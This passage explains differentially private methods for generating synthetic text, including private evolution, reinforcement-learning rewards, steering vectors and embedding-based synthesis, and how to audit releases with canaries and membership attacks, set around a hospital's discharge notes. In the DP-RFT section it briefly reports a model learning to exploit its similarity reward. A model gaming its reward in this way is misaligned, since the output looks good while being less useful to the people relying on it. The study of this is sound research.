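Clustering helped on all three datasets, but most of the improvement came from the simpler step of changing the model and prompt. The 2024 method already grouped records by label, such as positive and negative reviews, which left less room for clustering to improve the results.

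The hospital could take its cluster centres from a public medical encyclopaedia. Patients with rare conditions would gain little, because centres with few records are dropped after the count and their notes join larger clusters. Vinod and colleagues suggest combining clustering with InvisibleInk, but their proof assumes that the batches do not depend on the notes' contents, so the hospital would need a modified proof.

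### Guarantees that depend on the data

When a batch contains only hip fractures, nearly all the prompts lead to the same next word, and removing one patient changes almost nothing. The standard analysis doesn't use this, because it must hold for every possible dataset. The 2025 paper takes advantage of it by using the median of the clipped scores instead of the average.

Suppose five prompts give "fracture" clipped scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. The median is 2, and it stays at 2 whichever prompt the hospital removes. The average is 1.2, and removing the last prompt raises it to 1.6 if the software still divides by five. When the scores near the middle are close together, removing one prompt can barely change the median, so generating the token uses little of the privacy budget.

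Amin and colleagues add up these privacy losses for the text they actually generated. Using medians instead of averages lowered ε from 9.9 to 2.4 for the news text. With medians, ε was 2.2 for the Yelp text. It was 5.0 for New York Times articles because the reported ε is the highest of any batch, and a few batches had high losses. Quality was about the same as with averages.

These lower figures are not comparable with a standard ε, which covers every dataset the procedure might receive and is known before the hospital generates any text. A data-dependent ε applies only to these notes and this output, and the hospital learns its value afterwards. If it turns out to be 9 instead of 3, the hospital has to discard the text or accept the weaker protection.

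The value is itself private information. It might be 2.4 with the organ tuner's note in the data and 2.1 without it, so anyone who read the value would learn something about him. Vinod and colleagues note that such values generally need their own privacy protection before publication. They add that tuning these methods requires trials on the real notes, which use more of the privacy budget.

The hospital should therefore publish a standard ε. It can still compute the data-dependent ε privately to see in which batches the notes disagreed. It should not drop batches with a high data-dependent ε from the release, because that choice would depend on the private notes.

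## Selecting and steering a public model's text with private data

Private evolution needs only a model's finished text, whereas fine-tuning needs its weights and private prediction needs its token scores. A public model writes candidate notes without access to any private ones, and the hospital uses the private notes to decide which candidates to keep. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced the method for images. The method is based on evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary a population and keep the best members. Xie, Lin and colleagues adapted it to text as Aug-PE in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024).

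### One round of voting

A round of Aug-PE works as follows:

1. The hospital prompts a public model for candidate notes, using labels and keywords from public sources to vary them.
2. An embedding model computes an embedding of every candidate and every private note.
3. For each private note, the software finds the candidate with the nearest embedding and gives that candidate one vote.
4. The software adds Gaussian noise to every candidate's count and keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts.
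5. The public model rewrites each winner several times, either by paraphrasing it or by filling in blanks where the software has removed words. The winners and their rewrites become the candidates for the next round.

After 10 or 20 rounds, the hospital publishes the last set of winners. Unlike the text version, the original image method drew winners at random in proportion to their counts, which produced duplicates. In a comparison using GPT-2 and no privacy noise, the text version raised accuracy in predicting Yelp reviews' star ratings from 44.9 to 67.5 percent.

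The private notes never enter the language model. The hospital can run a small embedding model on its own machines and query a commercial model for everything else. The company that runs the commercial model sees only public prompts and the selected texts, and the differential privacy guarantee covers how those texts are selected.

Each private note adds one vote to one candidate per round, regardless of its length. Ten rounds with noise of standard deviation σ give the same privacy as one round with standard deviation σ/√10. At ε = 1 and the hospital's δ, one round needs noise with a standard deviation of 4.0 votes, while ten rounds need 12.6 in each round. At ε = 3, ten rounds need 4.6 in each round.

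If the public model writes 2,000 candidates, the 100,000 notes give them an average of 50 votes each. At ε = 1, the noise would rank a candidate with no votes above one with 50 in only about one of every 400 comparisons. A candidate about a rare condition might get five votes, and it would rank above a candidate with none only 61 percent of the time. The organ tuner's note would add one vote to the closest candidate, perhaps one about a fall from a ladder.

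A clinic with 1,000 notes and the same 2,000 candidates would average half a vote per candidate. Even with the larger δ that the rule of thumb gives for 1,000 records, the noise would be about 9 votes. The luckiest candidate would gain about 30 votes from noise alone, so the selection would be nearly random. With only 20 candidates, the clinic would get back to an average of 50 votes each but lose most of the variety.

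This method limits how many notes the hospital can publish. If the model rewrites each winner three times, only a quarter of the candidates are winners, so 2,000 candidates yield 500 published notes. To publish 50,000, the hospital would need 200,000 candidates, which would again leave each candidate with half a vote on average. The model could instead rewrite each of the 500 winners 100 times without further privacy loss, but the release would then be variations on 500 notes.

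Ponomareva and colleagues warn that private evolution may be harder than fine-tuning to adapt to patients with several notes. One simple solution is to split each patient's vote equally among their notes. With five notes, each gets a fifth of a vote, so the patient still changes the counts by at most one vote in total.

### How much the votes add

Xie and colleagues generated a few thousand synthetic texts for each of three datasets and trained small models on them. The table gives those models' accuracy on real data, in percent. The three middle columns are for ε = 1. The last column is for text that GPT-3.5 wrote from public prompts, with no votes.

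| Task | Private texts | Fine-tuned GPT-2 Large | Aug-PE with GPT-2 Large | Aug-PE with GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 without private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 1.9 million | 68.7 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 62.3 |
| Research area in a conference review | 8,396 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 41.9 | 34.4 |
| Recommendation in a conference review | 8,396 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 43.1 | 42.0 |
| Next word in a medical abstract | 75,316 | 31.1 | 27.2 | 32.4 | 31.9 |

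When both methods used GPT-2, fine-tuning clearly beat private evolution on medical abstracts, probably because GPT-2 had seen little medical writing. Switching private evolution to GPT-3.5 put it ahead on three of the four tasks, but most of that gain came from the stronger model. On medical abstracts, GPT-3.5 scored 31.9 with no private data, and the votes added half a point. With a current model that knows a lot of medicine, the votes should add a similarly small amount for the hospital.

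The votes helped most with research areas, where they added 7.5 points. This is surprising because there were 8,396 reviews for 8,000 candidates, or about one vote per candidate, while the noise was about 11 votes by the formula. The votes probably fell very unevenly, so a few popular candidates still stood out from the noise.

Private evolution also keeps producing fluent text when noise overwhelms the votes, because the output falls back to what the public model would have written anyway. Noisy fine-tuning damages the model itself. In a comparison of methods for images, Ponomareva and colleagues therefore prefer private evolution for fewer than 5,000 records or ε below 1. The clinic with 1,000 notes could follow this advice and still publish readable notes that reflect almost nothing about its patients.

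Xie and colleagues also compared the computing time for 100,000 synthetic Yelp reviews. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large took 1,764 GPU hours, and generating the reviews took another 7. Private evolution took 27 GPU hours with one rewrite per selected review and 139 with six.

### Subjects the public model does not know

Voting can only choose among texts the public model has written. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) describes each round as an attempt to move the synthetic texts closer to the private ones by rewriting them. According to *MAPLE* (2026), this works badly when the private texts are of a kind the model seldom writes, because the first candidates are far from the private texts and may need many more rounds. More rounds also need more noise, and 40 rounds need twice as much as ten.

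*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether synthetic text can pass on facts that the generator did not know. The researchers used about 200,000 texts about invented creatures and a similar number of news articles published after the generator's training data ended. The answer to each test question appeared in roughly 200 or more separate texts, so a private method could in principle learn it. They generated synthetic text with a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, trained the same model on that text, and tested it on the questions.

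| Training text for the one-billion-weight model | Correct answers, creatures | Correct answers, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic text from private evolution, ε = 10 | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Synthetic text from fine-tuning without privacy | 86.3% | 53.0% |
| The real texts | 88.2% | 51.3% |

Private evolution transferred no facts from the private data, even with a loose privacy budget. Liu and colleagues explain that the method can select texts in the right style but can't recover facts missing from the candidate texts.

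Fine-tuning with differential privacy was only slightly better. With a four-billion-weight model at ε = 10, it reached 3.9 percent on the creatures and 5.8 percent on the news, where the untrained model scored 14.1. At ε = 100 it reached 13.7 and 20.6 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that clipping is part of the reason, because unfamiliar names and numbers produce the largest gradients. If several hundred of the hospital's notes describe a new drug absent from the public model's training data, the released text may still contain no reliable information about it with either method.

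### Votes as a reward for training

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DP-RFT*, tried to get past the limits of a fixed model without showing it any private text. They adjusted the model's weights with reinforcement learning. The model writes a batch of synthetic documents from public prompts, and the software scores each one by its average similarity to all the private documents. For a synthetic document d, a batch of s documents and n private documents x₁ to xₙ,

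reward(d) = (1/n) · [ Σⱼ min(similarity(d, xⱼ), c) + noise ]

The cap c limits how much each private document can contribute to any one score. Each document contributes to all s scores in the batch, rather than to a single candidate as in Aug-PE, so the noise must have a standard deviation of σ · c · √s.

The noise on each score would be about 0.002 with 100,000 notes, a batch of 64, and the settings Xu and colleagues used for medical abstracts at ε = 1 (σ = 42, c = 0.5). With the same batch size and their settings for their smallest dataset, which had 700 meeting transcripts, the noise would be about 0.27, nearly as large as the similarities.

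When trained on similarity alone, the model also learned to exploit the reward, producing text with embeddings closer to the private documents but less useful for training other models. Xu and colleagues therefore gave a reward of zero to any document that strayed from its prompt, as judged by another language model, or missed the requested length. On medical abstracts without privacy noise, this change raised next-word accuracy from 36.9 to 38.3 percent for a model trained on the output.

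The table shows the next-word accuracy of GPT-2 after training on text from each source, at ε = 1. The last column gives the accuracy of GPT-2 trained directly on private documents with DP-SGD, which produces a model instead of a dataset.

| Dataset | Generator without private data | Aug-PE | DP-RFT | Direct private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 33.0% | 34.6% | 36.8% | 41.6% |
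| BBC articles | 33.5% | 32.3% | 33.9% | 39.3% |
| Chatbot conversations | 33.0% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Meeting transcripts | 24.0% | 34.0% | 33.4% | 42.1% |

DP-RFT beat Aug-PE in 31 of the 32 comparisons Xu and colleagues made across two downstream models and four privacy levels. On BBC articles, Aug-PE's text was worse than the generator's unselected text. DP-RFT's text was closer to the private documents on average, but Aug-PE matched the overall spread of the medical abstracts and chatbot conversations better, so DP-RFT may lose some variety.

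For 2,000 chatbot conversations, DP-RFT took about 41 GPU hours and Aug-PE about 100. Generating more text from the trained model takes little compute. Training requires the model's weights, but an outside company could hold them and do the training, receiving only noisy scores while the notes stay on the hospital's machines.

### Protecting only chosen secrets

In *Secret-Protected Evolution for Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary differential privacy wastes protection on harmless text. Their method protects a list of secrets, such as telephone numbers. An attacker who could guess a secret with probability p before the release must have at most probability r of reconstructing it afterwards.

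If an attacker has narrowed a patient's telephone number to 10,000 possibilities, a release with r/p = 10 can raise the chance of a correct guess from one in 10,000 to at most one in 1,000. Ordinary differential privacy with Gaussian noise at the hospital's δ limits the increase to a factor of 2.6 at ε = 1 and about 12 at ε = 3. The ratio has to suit the secret, because a ratio of 2 allows an attacker to become certain of a yes-or-no fact they already considered 50 percent likely.

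The method also replaces the private notes in the voting step with a few noisy cluster centres. On the Yelp reviews, this cut vote-counting time from more than eight hours per round to about two seconds. At r/p = 10, with a small Qwen model as the generator, classifiers trained on the method's text identified the research area of a conference review 37 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for Aug-PE at the same level of protection for secrets. Predictions of the reviewer's recommendation hardly improved.

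The hospital would give up much of its privacy protection for these gains. As with the confidential training described earlier, someone has to identify the secrets first. The guarantee does not limit what the release reveals through unmarked text, or membership inference in general. It may suit customer messages in which only account numbers are sensitive, but in a discharge note almost any detail can identify a patient.

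### Steering with one noisy vector

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EPSVec*, use the private texts once, to find a direction in which to push these hidden states:

1. A public model writes synthetic texts of the same kind as the private ones.
2. The software pairs each private text with a synthetic one, runs both through the model, averages each text's hidden states over its tokens, and subtracts the synthetic average from the private one.
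3. It clips the differences to a maximum length, averages them and adds Gaussian noise. The result is a vector that points from the model's usual writing towards the private texts.
4. During generation, it adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden states at every token.

Only calculating the vector uses the privacy budget, so the hospital can generate as many notes as it likes, of any length, at the model's normal speed. The hospital needs access to the model's internals but does no training.

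Banayeeanzade and colleagues used 500 private texts per category and a maximum length of 5.5, so replacing one text could move the average by at most 0.022. With 100,000 notes, the limit falls to 0.00011, so the hospital could add 200 times less noise for the same guarantee.

The method worked best with a base model, which has had no training to follow instructions and writes more varied text. A base model needs examples to imitate, so the private texts voted once on a pool of synthetic candidates, at ε = 0.1, and the two winners went into every prompt. The pool has to be small because the privacy budget is so small. When Sun and colleagues ran the method, they chose the pool size to minimise the chance that noise would pick a candidate with no votes.

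The table compares MAUVE scores at ε = 5. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a strict version of the measure, so the scores are not comparable with those in the previous section.

| Dataset | Private texts | Aug-PE | Private prediction with clustering | EPSVec | Real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 25,000 | 0.005 | 0.149 | 0.723 | 0.893 |
| Yelp reviews | 560,000 | 0.004 | 0.698 | 0.629 | 0.959 |
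| Biology abstracts | 25,000 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.622 | 0.966 |
| Conference reviews | 11,000 | 0.004 | 0.055 | 0.330 | 0.958 |

Private prediction did slightly better on Yelp, the largest dataset. On the others, it ran out of privacy budget before producing the 2,000 texts the test required.

The comparison with Aug-PE is less fair because Aug-PE used an instruction-tuned model, and EPSVec scored only 0.084 on the film reviews with such a model. A fairer test of the vector uses the base model with its two chosen examples, which scored 0.286 without the vector and 0.678 with it, at ε = 3. The vector did not make the text more useful for training a sentiment classifier, which was 86.3 percent accurate without the vector and 84.7 percent accurate with it.

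One average direction per category can probably convey the tone and layout of the hospital's notes, but not which drug its doctors prefer for a rare disease.

### Writing from noisy embeddings

Two methods from autumn 2026 group the private embeddings, publish a noisy centre for each group, and turn the centres back into text. The resulting text can represent many kinds of note.

*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (Pang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion language model to write the text. The model starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over many steps, revising as it goes. At each step, the method samples several ways of filling the blanks and keeps the one whose embedding is closest to the target. It then blanks out some words again, starting with those that contribute least to the match. Ordinary language models write from left to right, which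 makes it harder to steer a whole passage towards one embedding.

To test the steering alone, Pang and colleagues used the exact embeddings of real texts as targets. The median cosine similarity between generated text and its target was 0.91 for Yahoo questions and answers. For film reviews it was 0.60, compared with 0.28 without steering. They report that using noisy centres gave better fidelity and utility than private evolution or DP-SGD on two datasets, and much faster generation than private evolution. They used large pretrained diffusion models, which may explain why their results are better than those of Ochs and Habernal.

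The Yahoo result also shows that an embedding with no noise preserves enough of a text's meaning for someone to write a close paraphrase, so the hospital should treat its notes' embeddings as carefully as the notes.

Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, remove the need for any one organisation to hold all the texts. In their setting, each person keeps one text on their own device:

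1. The device computes the text's embedding, reduces it to fewer dimensions, and finds which cell of a random grid it falls in.
2. Two servers that do not share information count the texts in each cell, with privacy noise, and keep the cells with many texts.
3. Devices with texts in those cells contribute their embeddings to an encrypted, noisy average for each cell.
4. A public model turns the averages into text.

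Each device takes part in only two short phases, whereas a direct adaptation of Aug-PE would send thousands of candidates to every device in each of many rounds. Bao and colleagues report utility on four datasets comparable to that of the best method that collects the data centrally. A group of small clinics could use a scheme like this to generate synthetic notes together without pooling their records.

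Their method also offers what they call semantic support protection. A text counts as infrequent if fewer than t texts, including itself, lie within a distance r of it in embedding space. The protection requires that, with high probability, no synthetic text lies within r of an infrequent text. Differential privacy does not guarantee this, because a public model might by chance write something close to an infrequent text, such as one about an organ tuner's fall.

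The filter that deletes matching notes broke the guarantee in the cataract example because it left a gap only if the patient's note was in the data. This method also leaves gaps, but it excludes a region with very few notes whether or not one particular note is among them. The release therefore leaves out rare conditions by design.

### Choosing between the three routes

The table compares the main routes on the points most likely to decide the choice.

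| | Fine-tuning with DP-SGD | Private prediction | Private evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Weights | Token scores | Text output only |
| Number of private records | Best above 10,000 | At least 5,000, except for a handful of examples | Works with fewer, but the votes then add little |
| Size of the release | No limit | Limited by the budget | Limited by the number of votes per candidate |
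| Long documents | No extra budget | Every private token uses budget | No extra budget, but one embedding has to represent the whole document |
| Strict budget (ε of 1 or less) | Poor text, unless the dataset is very large | Very little text | Fluent text, close to the public model's own |
| Subjects far from the public model's knowledge | Learns the style, but few new facts | Takes words from the prompts if many records share them | Cannot use what the public model would not write |

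To publish 50,000 notes at ε = 3, the hospital should fine-tune an open model with several billion weights, if it can run one. For that many notes, private evolution would give each candidate an average of half a vote, against noise of nearly 5, and private prediction would need batches of nearly 16,000 notes. Notes ten times as long would strengthen the case for fine-tuning over private prediction, provided the model could handle them.

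If the hospital had no suitable hardware, it could use private evolution with a commercial model and publish a few hundred or a few thousand notes. That might be enough for researchers who want to design software around realistic examples, but not for those who want to train models on the notes.

The clinic with 3,000 notes could use private evolution with about 60 candidates, which would again give each one 50 votes. If it can run a model on its own machines, EPSVec is more promising. Either way, it should first check whether using its notes would give researchers anything they need that a good public model's text lacks.

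If the notes are in a language the public model writes badly, or describe treatments absent from its training data, the hospital should fine-tune or wait for a better model. It can test this choice on published case reports first.

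## Testing a release with membership attacks

Whichever method the hospital uses, it can miscalculate the ε it publishes. If the software shuffles notes into batches, for example, the true ε can be several times the stated one. The hospital can look for such errors by attacking its own release. If an attack identifies members more often than the stated ε allows, the stated ε is too low.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound

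The test needs records whose membership the hospital has decided at random:

1. The hospital writes 2,000 invented notes as canaries and tosses a coin for each. About 1,000 go into the private data and the rest stay out.
2. It generates the release as usual.
3. A program that sees only the release scores every canary by how strongly the release seems to reflect it.
4. The hospital flags every canary that scores above a cut-off and then checks which of them were in the data.

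Suppose the attack flags 180 of 1,000 members and 50 of 1,000 non-members, a true-positive rate (TPR) of 18 percent and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5 percent. The limit on attacks given earlier, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The hospital's δ of about three in a million is too small to matter here, so the raw result is ln(3.6), or about 1.3.

The raw figure of 1.3 does not account for chance. Another 2,000 canaries would give slightly different counts, so the hospital needs confidence limits on both rates. The usual limits for such counts put the true-positive rate at 15.7 percent or more and the false-positive rate at 6.5 percent or less, each with 97.5 percent confidence. Both limits hold together with at least 95 percent confidence, so at that level the hospital can say that ε is at least ln(15.7/6.5), or about 0.9. The table shows how this bound changes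 with the number of canaries when the attack performs equally well.

| Canaries in each group | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR at least | FPR at most | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 5 | 11.0% | 11.3% | None |
| 1,000 | 180 | 50 | 15.7% | 6.5% | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 1,800 | 500 | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.15 |

A lower bound of 0.9 on ε would disprove a stated ε of 0.5, but it is compatible with a stated ε of 3 and with a generator that has no privacy protection. The number of canaries also limits how high the bound can go. Even a perfect attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members gives a bound of only 5.6, so a test of this size could never disprove a stated ε of 6.

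The hospital can easily inflate the bound by mistake. If it picks the cut-off after learning which canaries were members, it will tend to pick one that gives a high bound by chance. Auditors also often plant several copies of each canary to strengthen its trace, and the bound then applies to the whole group of copies. If the hospital had planted 12 copies of each, the 0.87 would become a bound of about 0.07 for a single note under group privacy.

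The confidence limits also assume that the results for different canaries are independent, as they would be if the hospital ran the generator afresh for each one. Because thousands of training runs are impractical, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, prove that a version of the test is valid with one release, using only the flagged canaries. If the procedure satisfies differential privacy and a coin toss decided each canary's membership, each flagged canary was a member with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73 percent at ε = 1. In the example, 180 of the 230 flagged canaries (78 percent) were members. At ε = 1, a result at least that high would occur just under 5 percent of the time, so this test gives a lower bound on ε of about 1.0.

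### Real notes as controls

Amin and colleagues also run their tests without canaries, by randomly holding back some of the real records. Suppose the hospital generates its release from 80,000 notes and holds back 20,000. It lists details that occur in only one of the 100,000 notes, such as telephone numbers and unusual runs of words, and looks for them in the release. If the generator had learned nothing from the notes, about 80 percent of the matches would come from the notes it used, since those are 80 percent of the total.

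Amin and colleagues use the term "phantom disclosure" for a match with a note held back from training, which cannot be a leak. In a financial dataset, 271 of 763 matches of identifying details were phantom disclosures. An overlap audit without controls would have counted all 763 as leaks. A generator can print a real person's telephone number because it has learned the local area code, because it had already learned the format of telephone numbers, or because the number was in the web text used to train the public model.

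A random hold-out is a better control than the following year's notes, which might mention a new drug or follow a new template. A test could mistake such differences for leakage.

To turn the matches into a bound on ε, let M be the total number of matches, T the number that belong to notes the generator used, p the share of notes it used, and dᵢ the number of matches for patient i. With 95 percent confidence,

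ε ≥ ln((1 − p) / p) + ln(A / (1 − A)), where A = T/M − 1.22 · √(Σ dᵢ²) / M

Suppose the hospital finds 500 matches, 460 of them with notes the generator used, when about 400 would be expected by chance. If each match belongs to a different patient, A is 0.865 and ε is at least 0.47. If 50 patients account for ten matches each, A falls to 0.75 and the test gives no lower bound on ε, because one random choice determined the outcome of all ten of a patient's matches. The 500 matches then provide only as much evidence as 50 independent ones.

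Amin and colleagues tried the tests on several kinds of release. In one, a commercial Google model rewrote each record, with instructions to leave out identifying details and avoid copying sentences. The tests detected significant leakage from methods without differential privacy. Releases with differential privacy still contained a fair number of matches, but most were phantoms, and the estimated ε was consistent with the stated guarantee.

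In this example, the hospital can't use a fifth of its notes to produce the release, because the method requires holding them back. As with an overlap audit, publishing the result would use some of the privacy budget.

### Canaries that leave a trace in the text

A canary shows up in a release only if the generator retains it and it then affects the ordinary notes the generator writes. Meeus and colleagues found that canaries that are retained well can have little effect on those notes.

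Researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, separately on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews, 120,000 news items and 100,000 pairs of sentences. From each fine-tuned model they generated as many synthetic texts as there were real ones. They also wrote 1,000 canaries, mostly 50 words long, and planted 12 copies each of about half of them in the training data.

One attacker in the study can get each canary's probability from the fine-tuned model. The other has only the synthetic text and estimates the probability from how often each pair of consecutive words occurs in it. Both compare the result with the average for four reference models, two trained with the canary and two without it, to correct for canaries that would look probable anyway.

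The table gives the AUC of the attacks on canaries of unusual text that Mistral wrote. The third column is for an attacker who looks for synthetic texts that share many words with the canary, much as an overlap audit does. The last column is for a generator trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8.

| Private data | Attack on the model | Shared words in the release | Word pairs in the release | Word pairs in the release, ε = 8 |
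|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.999 | 0.547 | 0.620 | 0.48 |
| News items | 0.996 | 0.552 | 0.654 | 0.52 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.998 | 0.486 | 0.534 | 0.49 |

The model had memorised nearly every canary, but the release revealed little about them. As Meeus and colleagues made the canaries stranger, the attack on the model kept improving, while the attack on the release improved for a while and then did no better than guessing once the canaries approached random strings of words. Random words in the training data seldom influence what a model writes when it is asked for film reviews. The hospital's invented notes and locker numbers might therefore leave no trace in the release, even if the generator had memorised every number.

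Canaries worked best when they began like real text and ended strangely. On film reviews, with 16 copies of each canary, 30 ordinary words followed by 20 strange ones gave an AUC of 0.76, against 0.74 for ordinary text and 0.67 for canaries that were strange throughout. On news items, the best mixture scored 0.72, against 0.68 for ordinary text and 0.69 for canaries that were strange throughout. Meeus and colleagues suggest that the generator may produce a familiar opening on its own and then continue with part of what it retained. For the hospital, a good canary would open like any discharge note and then turn strange.

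At ε = 8 the attack did no better than guessing. With about 500 members and 500 non-members, guessing alone gives an AUC between 0.46 and 0.54 in 95 percent of tests. Meeus and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is a strong defence, and the result supports that conclusion for this attack. But the attack's AUC was only 0.53 to 0.65 without differential privacy, so it could not have fallen much. They also ran this test with the strange canaries, not the mixed ones, which are easier to detect.

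The formal guarantee is too weak to explain the result. At ε = 8 it allows an AUC of up to 0.9997, and including 12 copies of a canary raises the limit to that of ε = 96. The noise evidently protected against this attack much more than the guarantee ensures. The experiment adds a canary to a fixed dataset, which matches the add-or-remove definition of ε.

### An attack model trained on the release

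Weak canaries can make a model look safer than it is. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* notes that developers of the largest models report very limited memorisation after planting canaries and testing for them, but other researchers have extracted training data from such models.

In June 2026, a Google team published stronger canaries and a stronger attack in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned a version of Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights on about 466,000 emails from the Enron collection. To make canaries, they had the public version of the same model write emails at high temperatures, from 0.8 to 3. These emails are odd but usually grammatical. Writing them requires only the general format of the private data, so auditors can read the canaries and plant many copies without exposing anyone.

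The team planted 3,000 canaries, with ten copies of each, and kept another 3,000 out. The copies made up 6.4 percent of the training data, and Mitchell and colleagues say that a real deployment might use fewer to avoid affecting the model. They then generated 100,000 synthetic emails and attacked them as follows:

1. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the public model on the synthetic emails. They call the result the attack model.
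2. They computed the probability of the first 60 tokens of each canary under the attack model and under the public model.
3. They scored each canary c by the difference, score(c) = log Pr(c | attack model) − log Pr(c | public model).

A canary can slightly change the topics and vocabulary of thousands of synthetic emails without putting a recognisable phrase into any of them. When an attack model is fine-tuned on these emails, the small changes accumulate in its weights, and it then assigns higher probability to planted canaries than to similar ones that were not planted.

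Mitchell and colleagues' new attack was far stronger than the attack that counts word pairs. However, they ran the word-pair attack on a single release without reference models, which made it weaker than the version Meeus and colleagues used. The new attack also used no reference models, and Mitchell and colleagues expect that adding them would strengthen it.

Canaries written at the highest temperature were the easiest to tell apart from non-members. Mitchell and colleagues also tried the harder task of reconstruction. They gave the attack model the first 50 tokens of a canary and prompted it for the next ten. It completed significantly more of the planted canaries than of the unplanted ones, and those written at a temperature of 0.8 were the easiest to complete. As Ponomareva and colleagues explain, any successful reconstruction also gives a successful membership attack, because the attacker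 can guess that the reconstructed text was in the data. The attack model had access only to the synthetic emails, so the release alone revealed pieces of the originals.

The audit's published pseudocode passes the planted canaries to the step that trains the attack model, which would reveal to the model which canaries were planted. In the written description, the model trains only on the synthetic emails, so the pseudocode is probably wrong.

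Mitchell and colleagues report their results as μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, which also concerns adding or removing one record. The definition uses two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart. A procedure meets it if telling whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as telling which curve a single number came from. At μ = 1.35, an attacker could catch 75 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 25 percent. Mitchell and colleagues take the highest μ over many cut-offs. This is a fair way to compare attacks but overstates the leakage a little, for the same reason that choosing a cut-off afterwards does.

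Their main results are for a model trained without differential privacy. In further tests with differential privacy, their canaries revealed leaks in some cases where every other type of canary gave a μ below 1.35, which they treat as insignificant. That threshold is generous, since a μ of 1.35 corresponds to an ε of about 6.6 at the hospital's δ.

Like a simple search for canaries, this audit uses no privacy budget, because it needs only the release, the canaries and a public model. The audit by Meeus and colleagues would use some, because it trains its reference models on the private data.

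### Unusual records

In their September 2026 audit, Sun and colleagues measured the exposure of real records, each included only once, rather than invented canaries. They asked whether unusual records leak more than others, and tested fine-tuning with DP-SGD, private evolution and steering by a noisy vector on four datasets and at five privacy budgets.

The auditor first chooses a pool of targets, such as the records least like the rest, records with a rare label, or a random selection. In each round, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to add one target to the private data. All the other private records come from outside the pool. The attacker scores the target in 32 ways, including word-sequence probabilities, overlap and distances between embeddings. Sun and colleagues compared three attackers: one has only the release, one also has similar real texts, and one can also run the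 generator.

On high-risk records without differential privacy, the best attack had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 and caught 34 to 61 percent of members at a false-positive rate below 5 percent. With differential privacy, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.65, and the attack caught at most about 18 percent of members. The hospital's invented result of 180 and 50 canaries is about the best these attacks achieved against a protected release. Giving the attacker more knowledge changed which scoring method worked best but not how much information leaked.

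Differential privacy protected random records more than unusual ones. Without it, attackers gained little or nothing by targeting high-risk records, but under differential privacy those records were easier to detect than random ones at every privacy budget. This does not contradict the guarantee, which limits detection equally for all records, because ordinary records can still be further below that limit.

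Within a pool, the remaining leakage was uneven. About a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40 percent of it, and in one case 72 percent. The records in that tenth changed from release to release, and no property of a record predicted whether it would be among them. Some of the concentration may be chance, since the top tenth of any noisy set of scores holds more than a tenth of the total. Still, the hospital has to test each release, because it can't make one safe by finding the vulnerable patients in advance and leaving them out.

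Sun and colleagues describe their test as adding one record, but they define it as replacing one. The private dataset is the same size with or without the target, so another record takes the target's place when it is absent. Replacement can double ε, so a generator with ε = 4 for adding or removing a record has an ε of up to 8 in this test. An attack that catches 18 percent of members at a 5 percent false-positive rate gives a raw ε of 1.3 for replacement, but only about 0.64 for adding or removing a record.

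### Attack curves above the theoretical limit

An attack that beats the theoretical limit would be evidence of a faulty guarantee, and *SYNBENCH* appears to report such attacks in its membership audit. Sun and colleagues chose the most unusual records in each dataset as targets. They built 100 private datasets, gave each a 50 percent chance of including one target, and generated a separate release from each. The attacker estimated the target's probability from word sequences in the release and compared it with estimates from reference models trained on similar real text.

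They then plotted the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate and drew the theoretical limit for each ε on the same graph. Some of the curves crossed it:

| Private data | Private evolution: FPR range above the limit | DP-SGD fine-tuning: FPR range above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PsyTAR (patients' comments on drugs) | 10–20% | 85–100% |
| N2C2'08 (discharge summaries) | 10–20% | None reported |
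| DMSAFN (financial news) | 80–90% | 80–90% |

Sun and colleagues offer several explanations. Their targets were outliers, which are easier to detect. Some of the texts may have been in the public model's pretraining data, and private fine-tuning might reinforce what the model had already learned. PsyTAR, where the attack found a signal against both methods, had an estimated overlap of 9.5 percent with web text. They also point out that the crossings lie in narrow ranges, where a few errors can move the curve.

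Outliers and pretraining can explain why an attack comes close to a procedure's limit, but they cannot push it past the limit if the procedure is sound. The limit covers unusual records too. The public model is the same whether or not the target is in the private data, so pretraining raises the target's score in both cases.

Chance is a much better explanation. With 100 releases, each curve is based on about 50 members and 50 non-members. At a measured false-positive rate of 10 percent, the attack has flagged five non-members, and the true false-positive rate could be as high as 22 percent. To contradict ε = 0.5 with 95 percent confidence at that point, the attack would have to flag at least 26 of the 50 members, or 52 percent. The theoretical limit on the graph is only 16 percent, so a curve can rise well above it without disproving ε = 0.5.

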